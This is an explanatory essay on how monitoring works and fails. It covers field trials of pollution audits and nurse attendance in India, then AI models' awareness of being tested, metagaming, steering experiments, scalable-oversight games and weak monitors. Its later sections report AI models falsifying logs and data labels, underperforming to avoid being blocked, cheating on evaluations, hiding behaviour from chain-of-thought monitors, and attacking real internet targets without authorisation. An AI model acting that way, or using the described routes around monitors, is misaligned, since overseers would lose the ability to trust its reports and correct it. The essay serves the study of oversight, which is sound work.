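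The trial can't isolate the effect of the re-checks, because the reformed factories got all the changes together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. An auditor who gets higher pay but no re-checks can take the money and still misreport, and one who faces re-checks but still needs factories to hire him has a reason to stay lenient. Some separate evidence supports the bonus. When it began in 2010, the pollution that auditors reported at the reformed factories jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings vary), with no such jump at the others. But the bonus started for everyone in the reformed system at once, so another change at the same time could explain the jump.

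About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower at those in the reformed system (standard error 0.10). Much of the difference came from a few very dirty factories. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11. However, those factories had long records of violations, and the extreme readings were probably genuine.

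The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. One reason the rise was so small is that some factories were far over the limit. A standard measure of water pollution is how much oxygen the waste uses up as it decays, and the limit is 30 milligrams per litre. Factories that discharged their waste without further treatment averaged 191. A cut of 0.21 standard deviations, or about 43 milligrams per litre, would still leave their average at almost five times the limit.

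The other reason is that the Board rarely punished moderate violations severely. When it acted on a reading up to 1.5 times the limit, fewer than 10% of its actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off power. For readings above ten times the limit, the share was more than 70%. A factory slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to spend money on filters, even after its auditor began telling the truth.

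Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300. The Board issued new guidelines based on the findings, according to *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?*, a summary by the IGC, a research centre that supported the work. The trial ran for two years, and the gains might not last beyond that, because the colleges might start colluding with the auditors they re-check.

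AI companies could pay into a similar fund and accept whichever evaluator it assigned. But an evaluator may need months to learn a company's systems, so drawing a new one every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial auditors, who face the same problem. An evaluator with a fixed term of several years still wouldn't need the company's goodwill to keep its job, as long as the company also had no say in the evaluator's next assignment.

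### Twice as many inspections, little more compliance

The second trial concerned the Board's own inspectors, whom the factories neither choose nor pay. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) covers 960 factories, including the 473 from the audit trial. In the year before the trial, these factories were inspected an average of 1.2 times, and about 40% were inspected less often than the rules prescribed.

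The researchers gave the Board the resources to bring half of the factories up to the prescribed minimum number of inspections. According to J-PAL's summary of the trial, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, each of these factories got one visit in the first quarter and had a 66% chance of another in each remaining quarter, or about three visits a year. A lottery assigned the extra visits, so inspectors could not direct them at factories they suspected. The total number of inspections more than doubled.

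Extra inspections hardly changed compliance. The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports figures for factories that received no other treatment from this trial. Among these, the share of readings within the limit was 2.5 percentage points higher at factories with extra inspections than the 59.5% at the others (standard error 2.4), and average pollution was almost the same. Shortly before the final measurements, the Board also sent some factories a letter reminding them of the limits. The letter had no significant effect either, so ignorance of the rules was probably not the problem.

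The Board also didn't treat the extra inspections as less serious. The officials who decided on penalties didn't know which factories were in the trial, and they responded to similar findings in similar ways. But they were lenient with all factories. Even after a reading more than five times the limit, they took no further action about 70% of the times they could have.

Duflo and colleagues think the extra visits achieved little because they went to the wrong factories. The Board saves its heaviest penalties for extreme polluters, and random visits found fewer of them than visits the inspectors chose themselves. In the deterrence condition, doubling the check rate q has little effect on a factory whose expected penalty is close to zero even if an inspector catches it.

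Suppose that 10 of 100 factories pollute heavily enough to risk a serious penalty. If the Board assigns 100 extra visits by lottery, about 10 will go to these factories. If inspectors choose the targets and send 30 visits there, the same budget buys three times as many visits to the only factories likely to respond. Inspectors need only rough hunches to do this, since 70 of their 100 visits still go to the other factories.

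### Putting a value on the inspectors' judgement

In the trial, the treated factories got more inspections, and inspectors had no say in where the extra ones went. Separating the effects of these two changes would have required another group of factories where inspectors could allocate the extra visits as they liked. The researchers used a mathematical model instead.

In the model, the Board sees an imperfect signal of how much each factory pollutes and sends its inspectors where it expects them to reduce pollution most. After an inspection, the Board can warn the factory, punish it or leave it alone, and the factory can install equipment or ignore the Board and risk closure. The researchers reconstructed these exchanges from the Board's files. One exchange went through 13 steps in just over nine months, with two closure orders and three rounds of improvements before the Board was satisfied.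 The lottery made the model more credible because it gave some factories extra visits regardless of how much they polluted.

The estimates suggest that the Board targets its visits aggressively. Half of the factories get less than one visit a year, while those it expects to pollute the most may get ten. In simulations, inspections reduce pollution three times as much when the Board chooses the factories as when the same number of inspections are assigned at random.

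That threefold advantage comes from the model, and the trial did not measure it directly. It also depends on the assumption that the Board uses its discretion to cut pollution. Inspectors could instead use it to spare friends or factories that bribe them, which is the usual argument for taking that discretion away. They found more extreme polluters than the lottery did, which suggests that they were mostly targeting the right factories, but some of them may still have been protecting particular ones.

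### When to use a lottery

The inspection trial is good evidence that random checks are not always better than targeted ones. Random selection wastes most checks when serious violators are rare and the monitor already has some idea who they are. Targeting loses this advantage if violators can easily make themselves look innocent, or if the people choosing the targets have something to gain from avoiding violators.

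This doesn't contradict the trials in Chile and Rajasthan, which tested whether checks should be a surprise. An inspector can pick a factory because he suspects it and still arrive unannounced.

Random checks were useful in the audit trial because they let the researchers estimate how often auditors lied without relying on anyone's suspicions. The auditors could not predict which factories the colleges would visit, and nobody had to single out an auditor. Like a tax authority, the Gujarat Board could keep a small share of its own checks random to find out what its targeting misses. That might be quite valuable, because Duflo and colleagues also found that the Board's information about pollution was poor.

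By analogy, an AI developer that reviews its AI agents' work faces a similar choice. If a few transcripts contain nearly all the serious violations and a filter can find many of those transcripts, reading at random is a poor way to catch violations. That changes if the agent has learned to make its violations look like ordinary work, because the filter will then flag the wrong transcripts.

### Nurses in Udaipur

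Better monitors and better targets are of little use if the people in charge don't want to punish anyone. Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008), in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, describe a scheme to get nurses to come to work at village health centres in Udaipur, a district of Rajasthan. In an earlier survey, these centres were closed 56% of the time during working hours, mostly because the nurse was absent.

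A local charity, Seva Mandir, installed machines that stamped the date and time, and nurses had to stamp a register three times a day. A lottery chose 33 of the 72 centres with one nurse for monitoring. Seva Mandir monitored these centres only on Mondays, when the nurse was supposed to stay at the centre. In February 2006 the district's chief medical officer announced the penalties. A nurse absent on more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay for each absence, and if it happened again she would be suspended.

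Seva Mandir also sent staff to visit the centres unannounced and photograph whoever was there. The table shows how often they found the nurse present on Mondays in one-nurse centres.

| | Monitored nurses | Other nurses | Difference (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to October 2006 | 59% | 30% | 27.9 | 14.8 |
| November 2006 to June 2007 | 43% | 43% | 2.9 | 10.5 |

The differences are adjusted for the timing of the visits, so they don't exactly match the percentages. The estimate of the early gain is imprecise, but in a parallel trial in centres with two nurses, attendance also improved at first and the effect was gone by the summer of 2007. The scheme no longer affected attendance about 18 months after it began.

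The official records showed more "exempt days", when a nurse was supposedly on other duties, and more "machine problems", but no increase in absences. Some machines looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall. A nurse could also delay the replacement of a broken machine by staying away from the centre, because Seva Mandir's staff had to meet her there to fix it.

Exempt days required the cooperation of the nurses' supervisors, who were supposed to verify them and dock pay. The increase in exempt days came from activities that nobody could check, such as "surveys", while the number of official meetings hadn't increased. Banerjee and colleagues could not get the supervisors' own lists, so they don't know whether supervisors invented these duties or just accepted the nurses' excuses. The chief medical officer was receiving graphs from Seva Mandir that showed exempt days rising, but few nurses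 lost any pay in the later months.

The officials had little to gain from enforcing the rules. They could hardly refuse the scheme, because the head of the district wanted it, but they also had to deal with angry nurses. Granting exemptions avoided complaints from both. Patients didn't complain much. Most had already turned to private healers and doctors, and patient numbers at the centres didn't rise when the nurses came to work. Seva Mandir had halved teachers' absences in its own schools with a similar combination of monitoring and pay, which suggests that the health administration was the weak point in Udaipur.

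J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* concludes that such schemes quickly collapse if supervisors have any discretion over whether to apply the penalties. But in Gujarat, discretion over whom to inspect seems to have helped. An organisation can let its monitors follow their suspicions and still fix in advance what happens to anyone they catch.

### Can't see, won't see, won't act

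Monitoring failed for different reasons in these cases, and a remedy for one would not have worked for another. Tax auditors missed Americans' offshore accounts mostly because they lacked the banks' records. Gujarat's private auditors could see the pollution but had a financial reason not to report it. In Udaipur, the machines recorded attendance well enough at first, but the administration stopped acting on the records.

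In the deterrence condition, d is low both for an auditor who can't see violations and for one who won't report them. The number of violations they report doesn't distinguish the two, but changing their incentives can. When the Gujarat auditors' pay no longer depended on the factory, the same audit firms reported far more violations. Different pay would not have helped tax auditors find a Swiss bank account they had no way to see.

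If officials don't act on findings, the penalty F shrinks in practice. An outsider can look for this by comparing violations with penalties, but in Udaipur that comparison would have missed the problem, because an exempt day did not count as an absence. Counting the exemptions and the broken machines too would have been better. Someone reviewing an AI company's internal monitoring could likewise ask how many alerts staff had dismissed and how often the monitor had been offline.

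A monitoring system can have several of these problems at once, and fixing one may only reveal another. Honest audits in Gujarat reduced pollution at the dirtiest factories, where the Board was willing to impose heavy penalties, but did little about the many factories moderately over the limit. The Board's reluctance to penalize those factories heavily also limited the effect of more inspections.

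Re-checks can't reveal a violation that the re-checker also misses, just as comparing tax auditors' findings can't reveal an account that none of them can see. If neither the auditors nor the engineering colleges had been able to detect a pollutant, the auditors would still have earned their accuracy bonus.

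## AI models that recognise tests and oversight

The private auditors in Gujarat could not tell which of their readings the engineering colleges would repeat. AI developers want their safety tests to be as hard to identify, but models often write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. The worry is that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, as Volkswagen's cars did. There is strong evidence that models can recognise tests, but the evidence on how they then behave is mixed, and some of it suggests the opposite of what is feared.

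### How researchers measure awareness

The simplest way to check whether a model recognises a test is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. A second model usually reads it and counts the samples that mention a test. This misses anything the first model doesn't write down, and it can overlook written mentions too. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined o3, one of the company's earlier reasoning models. During training, o3 began to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be grading it, and the researchers needed extensive manual review to notice.

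Another method is to show a model finished transcripts and ask which of them come from tests. *LLMs Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) did this with material from 61 datasets. Given one test and one real conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. This measures how well a model can identify tests when asked, but it may not do so unprompted during a task such as fixing a bug.

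Researchers can also look inside the model, which computes long lists of numbers called activations as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to tell from these activations whether the model is reading a test or real work, so it can detect awareness that the model never states. But the probe may respond to anything that differs between the two kinds of text, such as tidier formatting, even if the model infers nothing from the difference. Anthropic has also used a language model to translate activations into words, although the translations may include made-up details.

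These internal methods don't always agree. *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?*, a collection of posts on the forum LessWrong, compares several of Anthropic's system cards, the reports that developers publish about a new model's abilities and safety. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs of awareness, mostly unspoken, in 7.6% of the model's turns and could not classify another 9.4%. It also found that its probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the translator. Nobody has a reliable measure of awareness to check either method against.

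Probes suggest that larger models are better at telling tests from real use. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues probed 15 models ranging from 0.27 billion to 70 billion weights. Awareness rose with size along a power law, so each doubling in size multiplied it by about the same factor. They say this makes it possible to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models. That goes too far, because a model can represent tests and real use differently and still behave the same way in both.

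### Figures from late 2026

The newest models show more awareness than the ones before them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two sets of figures. The first comes from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, which put the model through six scenarios designed to reveal deception or sabotage. The second comes from OpenAI's replay of 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI kept each conversation up to the last step and let the new model take that step with simulated tools. The figures for Anthropic's latest model come from its system card, as reported by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

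| Test | Where researchers looked for awareness | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's scenarios | Chain of thought | 27.7% (GPT-5.5) | 41.1% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Replayed Codex tasks | Chain of thought | 2.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 9.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Anthropic's automated audits | Internal activity | 36% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 43% (Claude Mythos 5.2) |

How often a model mentions being tested depends at least as much on the test as on the model. Astra mentioned a test about four times as often in Apollo's scenarios as in the replayed tasks, and Apollo's figure rose to 50.6% when Astra reasoned at maximum effort. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, stated awareness in less than 2% of one set of Anthropic's audits, but in 21.3% of tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. An awareness rate therefore means little unless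 the test is named.

Anthropic's 43% also comes from a stricter measure than the others. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more requires a link between the model's internal awareness and a concrete choice. If the judge is right, awareness shaped what Mythos 5.2 did in 43% of the audits. But it could have made the model more careful or more reckless than usual, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect.

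In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, while Astra did so in only 17 of 10,000. But Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, in either direction, because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested and Apollo had only three days to test it.

OpenAI tried to account for test awareness in its replayed tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra received about 57% fewer. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but unstated awareness might explain part of it, and the number of flags is small.

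### How training makes models adapt

Unlike the fish sellers in Chile, a model can adapt to checks it does not remember, because training changes the model itself. If thinking about what a grader wants raises the reward even slightly, reinforcement learning makes that thinking more common, even if the developer does not intend it.

OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for any reasoning about grading, rewards or oversight that goes beyond what the task describes. Metagaming is broader than evaluation awareness because it can also happen in real use, as when a model follows an instruction only because someone might check the logs. A model can also misjudge the oversight, for example by correctly concluding that it is in a safety test but wrongly assuming that the test rewards obeying a dangerous instruction.

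To see where o3's metagaming came from, the researchers tested versions of the model saved during training meant to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. They used alignment tests, which check whether a model lies, cheats or deliberately underperforms. The share of samples in which o3 mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. That share stayed at zero on tests of engineering ability, so o3 had not begun to mention alignment tests everywhere. Metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in one test metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

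This growth in awareness did not make o3 behave better in the alignment tests. In many of them, the rate of misbehaviour stayed high or rose.

One experiment suggests that incentives affect how aware a model is of being tested. The researchers told o3 that its knowledge was being evaluated. In one version, a score above a threshold would block the model's deployment, which gave it a reason to underperform. In the other, a score below the threshold would block deployment. During training, awareness increased significantly only in the first version. This resembles the behaviour of the American counties that cleaned their air on sampling days mainly when they were close to the legal limit. A less worrying explanation is that a model that has become better at reasoning may have more to say about a test that punishes good answers, because such a test is strange.

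The effects of later training, including safety training, varied widely between tests. The table compares o3 near the end of its capabilities training with the version that OpenAI released.

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid a penalty | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Underperforming to avoid being blocked | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
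| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given | Not given |

The log test is the hardest to interpret, although its result looks the best. The model may have learned to keep honest records for the right reasons, in which case it no longer needed to think about who was watching. Or it may have kept thinking about oversight without writing it down. The researchers cannot yet tell which, because both would produce the same chain of thought and the same honest log.

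Penalising what a monitor sees can teach a model to hide a behaviour instead of giving it up. Developers therefore try to keep rewards from depending on the chain of thought, but Anthropic accidentally let this happen in about 7.8% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. OpenAI expects that training against probes could go wrong in the same way. It is using the metagaming that models write down to test other detection methods before that evidence disappears.

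A developer can also teach a model to recognise a particular test by training it on similar ones. Anthropic found that a set of tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 closely resembled some of the model's training material. On those tests, the model's stated awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% in the later stages of training. When METR reviewed Claude Opus 4.6, the model behaved deceptively on reworded versions of a well-known test but not on the original wording. METR took this as a sign that training had fitted the model to the specific prompts. Some carmakers similarly tuned their engines to the official driving cycle.

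### What awareness does to behaviour

If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, it should behave worse when it is less able to recognise the test. Anthropic tries to reduce this recognition by steering, which means adding or subtracting a pattern of activations while the model runs. The researchers find the pattern by comparing activations on prompts that look like tests with those on prompts that don't. They then suppress the pattern and count how often the model misbehaves.

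*Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* collects the figures below from the system cards. They show the largest increase that any of the patterns produced.

| Model | Misbehaviour in ordinary tests | With awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 12% | About 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 8% | 17.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.5% | 3.2% |

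In the ordinary tests, Opus 4.6 appears to be a clear improvement on Opus 4.5, but the two behave almost the same when their awareness of being tested is suppressed. Much of the apparent progress may therefore resemble the official fuel savings of European cars, which were mostly absent on the road. The two more recent models misbehaved much less in both conditions. In the earlier models, most of the increase in misbehaviour under suppression came from cooperation with harmful requests. In Opus 4.7, the largest increase was in unprompted deception, though the rate stayed below 2%. For the newer Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports significantly more stated awareness of being tested than in earlier models, but only modest effects on behaviour.

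Steering is crude, so these figures could be wrong in either direction. In one highly unrealistic test of Opus 4.6, it lowered measured awareness only from 98% to 62%, which suggests that such experiments can understate the effect of awareness. Steering could also exaggerate that effect by directly making a model more harmful. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that only one of four Anthropic steering methods transferred to another company's model, Kimi-K2.5, and that this method changed harmfulness along with awareness.

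A simpler experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut. When one added line said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate hardly changed (57% to 53%). Fable 5.2's result is what we would expect from a model that games its tests, but it comes from a single task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

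OpenAI got a different result with its own models. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, gave models long tasks in which they came across a warning, restriction or other obstacle. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation changed its success rate substantially. The rate moved in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction if it was false.

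The two results may be compatible. The line that peralice added described the benchmark as a measure of behaviour, so it also gave Fable 5.2 a strong hint about the test's purpose. Without such a hint, a model that recognises a test may not know how to change its behaviour. If this explanation is right, counting how often models mention a test measures the wrong thing, and researchers should record what a model thinks the test is for.

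### Models that behave worse in tests

Hsu and Arnesen also compared the models' decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six models they studied did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose. For instance, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would obey in real work, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. The comparison depends on how closely the two sets of decisions match, and the real decisions may have been easier.

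A model can also do harm when it wrongly believes it is being tested. If a Volkswagen's software misclassified ordinary driving as a test, the car just polluted less, but a model that mistakes a real computer system for a simulated one may attack it. In two separately reported incidents, Claude agents taking cybersecurity tests attacked real targets on the internet without authorisation. They sometimes appeared to believe that parts of their surroundings, including the people they were attacking, were simulated. Anthropic described the incidents it had reported as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

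*Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* disagrees with that description, because a habit of forming convenient false beliefs could lead to much worse behaviour later. It lists Rajamanoharan and Nanda's *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* among earlier reports of models that voice such beliefs when the beliefs help them finish a task. The disagreement is about how reasonable the agents' beliefs were. Cybersecurity tests usually are simulated, so an agent has some reason to expect a simulation, but that excuse weakens as contrary evidence builds up.

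The same question complicates AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. The tests simulated difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out using the internet more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, the 60 runs are weak evidence of what it would do in a real one. AISI does not yet know whether this suspicion influenced Astra's actions.

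### Whether stated awareness causes anything

A model that mentions a test and then refuses a harmful request might have refused anyway. To find out whether mentioning a test changes the answer, researchers have edited the reasoning of eight models whose weights are public. Adding a sentence about a possible test a third of the way through the reasoning had almost no effect on answers about safety, alignment, moral dilemmas or politics. Adding it at the beginning had more effect, shifting answers to political questions about 11 percentage points towards taking no position. The models seem to settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards.

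This is good evidence against treating every mention of a test as a sign of gaming, but weaker evidence that awareness is harmless. The models already gave few unsafe answers, so awareness could not have made them much safer. When the researchers deleted a mention of the test and let a model continue, it often wrote another, which suggests that deleting the words did not remove the awareness.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* describes a model that researchers had trained to behave differently in tests. Steering it towards recognising a test changed its behaviour without a matching increase in how much it mentioned tests, so awareness can affect behaviour without appearing in the chain of thought. When the model did state its awareness, doing so strengthened the change in behaviour. Because the model was trained to behave differently in tests, these results don't show how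 often the same thing happens in other models.

There is also no simple link between capability and misbehaviour in tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules about what a model may do. Every model AISI examined broke the rules or went outside the task's scope at least some of the time, but more capable models did not do so consistently more or less often. AISI concludes that the details of training, including alignment training, substantially shape this behaviour. If test awareness rises with model size but cheating does not, awareness alone can't determine how much a model cheats.

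AISI's figures are lower bounds, because an automated monitor found the cheating and may have missed some of it. If more capable models are better at cheating unnoticed, attempts could be rising even while detected attempts stay flat. Asking the models was not a reliable check, because they did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half of the time. Often they had not reasoned about the action in their chain of thought. Some of the models that called it permissible may have misunderstood the rules.

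### Tests built from real work

The most direct remedy is to make tests look more like real use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) updated Petri, an open-source tool in which one model audits another, with ways to make scenarios more realistic. In later work on coding tasks, Anthropic gave the auditing model real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. A judge model compared each audit with a transcript of real use and picked the one that seemed more realistic. It picked the audit 4.6% of the time without these materials and 32.8% of the time with them. A judge that could not tell the two apart would pick the audit 50% of the time.

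OpenAI came closer with its replayed Codex tasks, where a judge mistook Astra's simulated transcript for the real one 42.6% of the time. The judges and tasks were different, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI's method is better. Even when a judge can't tell a simulation from real use, the tested model might. Astra mentioned a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% for the models in the original traffic. Some of that difference may be due to Astra itself, since the original traffic came from several models. On the broader measure of metagaming, OpenAI found almost identical rates in the simulation and in real use.

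*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that, in its scenarios, test awareness depended more on whether anyone would plausibly set the task than on how realistic the details were. A fake company with convincing e-mails and file names may still be recognisable as a test if the scenario places a secret next to an obvious reason to misuse it. Removing instructions that told the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated awareness of being tested, even in capable models.

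Real work has the opposite problem, because it seldom leads a model to do anything serious. Astra had 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600, so a test of 1,000 ordinary tasks would produce fewer than one on average. Testers can plant more opportunities for misconduct, but each one makes the test less ordinary and easier to recognise. They will probably need both kinds of test, and should expect their evidence to be weakest on rare, severe cases.

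Developers can also keep some tests out of training. OpenAI built two of Astra's alignment tests after its training had finished. One tested whether the model would respect a barrier such as an access error or a content restriction. Astra tried to get around the barrier in 19% of runs at maximum effort, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Training on the test can't explain this improvement. But a new test can still look like a test, so this precaution guards against memorised answers but doesn't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

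*Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) goes further and proposes removing details of specific tests and oversight from the text that models first learn language from. So far, the proposal rests on intuition and conceptual argument. Filtering would leave a capable model with less information about tests and oversight, but it might still infer a good deal from the test itself, much as a factory could work out the EPA's unpublished calendar.

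Outside evaluators usually can't measure a model's unspoken awareness of being tested. Apollo Research (2026) argues that they need access to the model's internal activity, partly so that they can run their own steering experiments. They may not even be able to read the model's written reasoning. Apollo could read Astra's reasoning for two of its three days of testing. It couldn't read GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it compared Astra's awareness with that of the older GPT-5.5.

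OpenAI has also begun to directly track the gap between models' behaviour in tests and in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did for their six models. This is the closest equivalent to the satellite data on American air quality, because it can reveal a difference in behaviour whether or not the model mentions a test. But the satellite measured the air in the same way on sampled and unsampled days, whereas in real use nobody has planted the violation or written down the right answer in advance. A person or another model therefore has to recognise a bad decision when it occurs.

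## AI monitors that are weaker than the models they watch

When an AI company uses one model to check another, it wants a monitor it can trust more than the model being checked, which often means an older and less capable model. Methods for supervising a system more capable than its supervisor are called scalable oversight. A monitor can fail because it lacks ability, because it lacks information (like the tax auditors who had no Swiss bank records), or because nobody told it what to look for. Only the lack of ability is bound to get worse as the monitored models improve.

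### Oversight as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play games in which an attacker tries to get away with something and a monitor tries to stop it. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings gives the expected result. If the attacker's rating is D points higher than the monitor's, the monitor wins with probability

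1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

The monitor wins half the time when the ratings are equal, 24% of the time when it is 200 points behind, and 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind.

Each model got one rating as an attacker and another as a monitor in each game. It also had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. People would prefer the answer of a model rated 400 points higher about ten times out of eleven. How much of that advantage carries over depends on the game. Engels and colleagues assume that general ability makes no difference until a model can play at all, then raises its rating in that game linearly, and stops mattering once the model plays perfectly. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, even if one is far more intelligent.

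The last column of the table estimates how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points above the monitor.

| Game | What the attacker tries to do | Who gained more from general ability | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Persuade a judge of the wrong answer while a second debater defends the right one | Monitor | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Stay hidden among five villagers and eliminate them | Monitor | 13.5% |
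| Backdoor Code | Hide a malicious function in a working program | Attacker | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company in a role-play | Monitor | 9.4% |

Debate is not clearly an exception, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, whereas a monitor that plays the other games at random almost never wins.

Engels and colleagues calculated these percentages from lines fitted to the ratings, not from observed win rates. In the Backdoor Code games they ran, even the strongest attackers won hardly more than half of their games against the weakest monitors, so the 10.0% seems to depend on extending the lines well beyond the results.

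The effect of a capability gap also differed between the games. In Backdoor Code, more capable attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the monitor. In terms of the deterrence condition, capability increased the number of viable violations but did not lower the recognition rate d. In Debate and Wargames, the attackers' ratings hardly changed with general ability. The 9.4% in Wargames therefore reflects how hard that game is for a monitor more than the effect of a 400-point gap.

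### Chains of monitors

A developer could try to bridge a large capability gap in small steps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose a monitor has a 400-point advantage in some game over an equally capable attacker, and each point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating in the game. If the monitor oversees a model with 800 more points of general ability, the monitor's rating will be 400 points below the model's.

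| Number of steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Splitting the gap into steps helps at first because each monitor faces an opponent closer to its own ability, but with too many steps, the small risks add up. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best when a monitor has no advantage over an equally capable attacker. In that case, oversight across a 400-point gap would succeed 9% of the time with one step and 6% with two.

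The percentages in the last column already account for this, since they assume the best number of steps for each game. They also assume failures at different steps are independent, but models that share training data and methods may well share blind spots, and a bad model that passes an early check becomes the monitor for the next one.

### What the games leave out

The attackers in these games misbehaved because a prompt told them to. Engels and colleagues would have preferred to train models to deceive over time, but they could not retrain the many proprietary models they used. The backdoors only had to pass automated tests and were often obvious to humans, whereas a real attacker might spread an attack over several files. In Debate, two capable models might cooperate to mislead the judge instead of opposing each other. A model that describes a clever escape in a role-play may be unable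 to carry it out.

The games also leave out most of what mattered in the cases involving people and firms. The monitor checks every attempt, so the check rate q is always 1. Nobody is penalised afterwards, and the attacker doesn't learn from earlier games how the monitor searches. The monitor has no second measurement of the same behaviour. The study is useful for estimating how recognition changes with capability, but a developer would have to repeat it with its own models and tasks before relying on any of the numbers.

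### Violations that a short program catches

A monitor can also do badly at a task that requires little ability. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested monitors on an assistant that serves many customers and sometimes gives one customer's personal data to another. The monitor reads a request and a reply, then approves or blocks the reply. In the easiest version, the leaked data is not the kind the customer asked for. For example, a customer asks for a delivery address and gets another customer's blood type, O+.

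A 20-line program that checks whether the value is on a list of possible values for that field got every case right. Nine language models averaged 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. The score is the average of the share of leaks blocked and the share of clean replies approved, so a monitor that blocks everything gets 50%.

More capable models did not do noticeably better. The correlation between capability and the size of the shortfall was 0.15, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.71). But with only nine models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so a moderate link is still possible. The models ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all well behind the best models of late 2026.

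Xu then added one sentence asking the monitor whether the stated value was the right kind for the field. Among the seven models that took both versions of the test, the average score rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to a perfect score. The models could evidently recognize that O+ is not an address, but most did not check until prompted. The remaining 16 points are unexplained and could reflect a lack of ability.

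### When a single transcript is not enough

No monitor can recognise a leak from the reply alone if the leaked value is another customer's ordinary address. Suppose half of all leaks look ordinary and the other half contain the wrong kind of value. The best possible monitor blocks the wrong kind and approves everything else, so it catches 50% of leaks and approves all clean replies, for a score of 75%. If all leaks look ordinary, the best possible score is 50%. Xu proves that a ceiling of this sort applies to any monitor that reads a single transcript, however capable it is.

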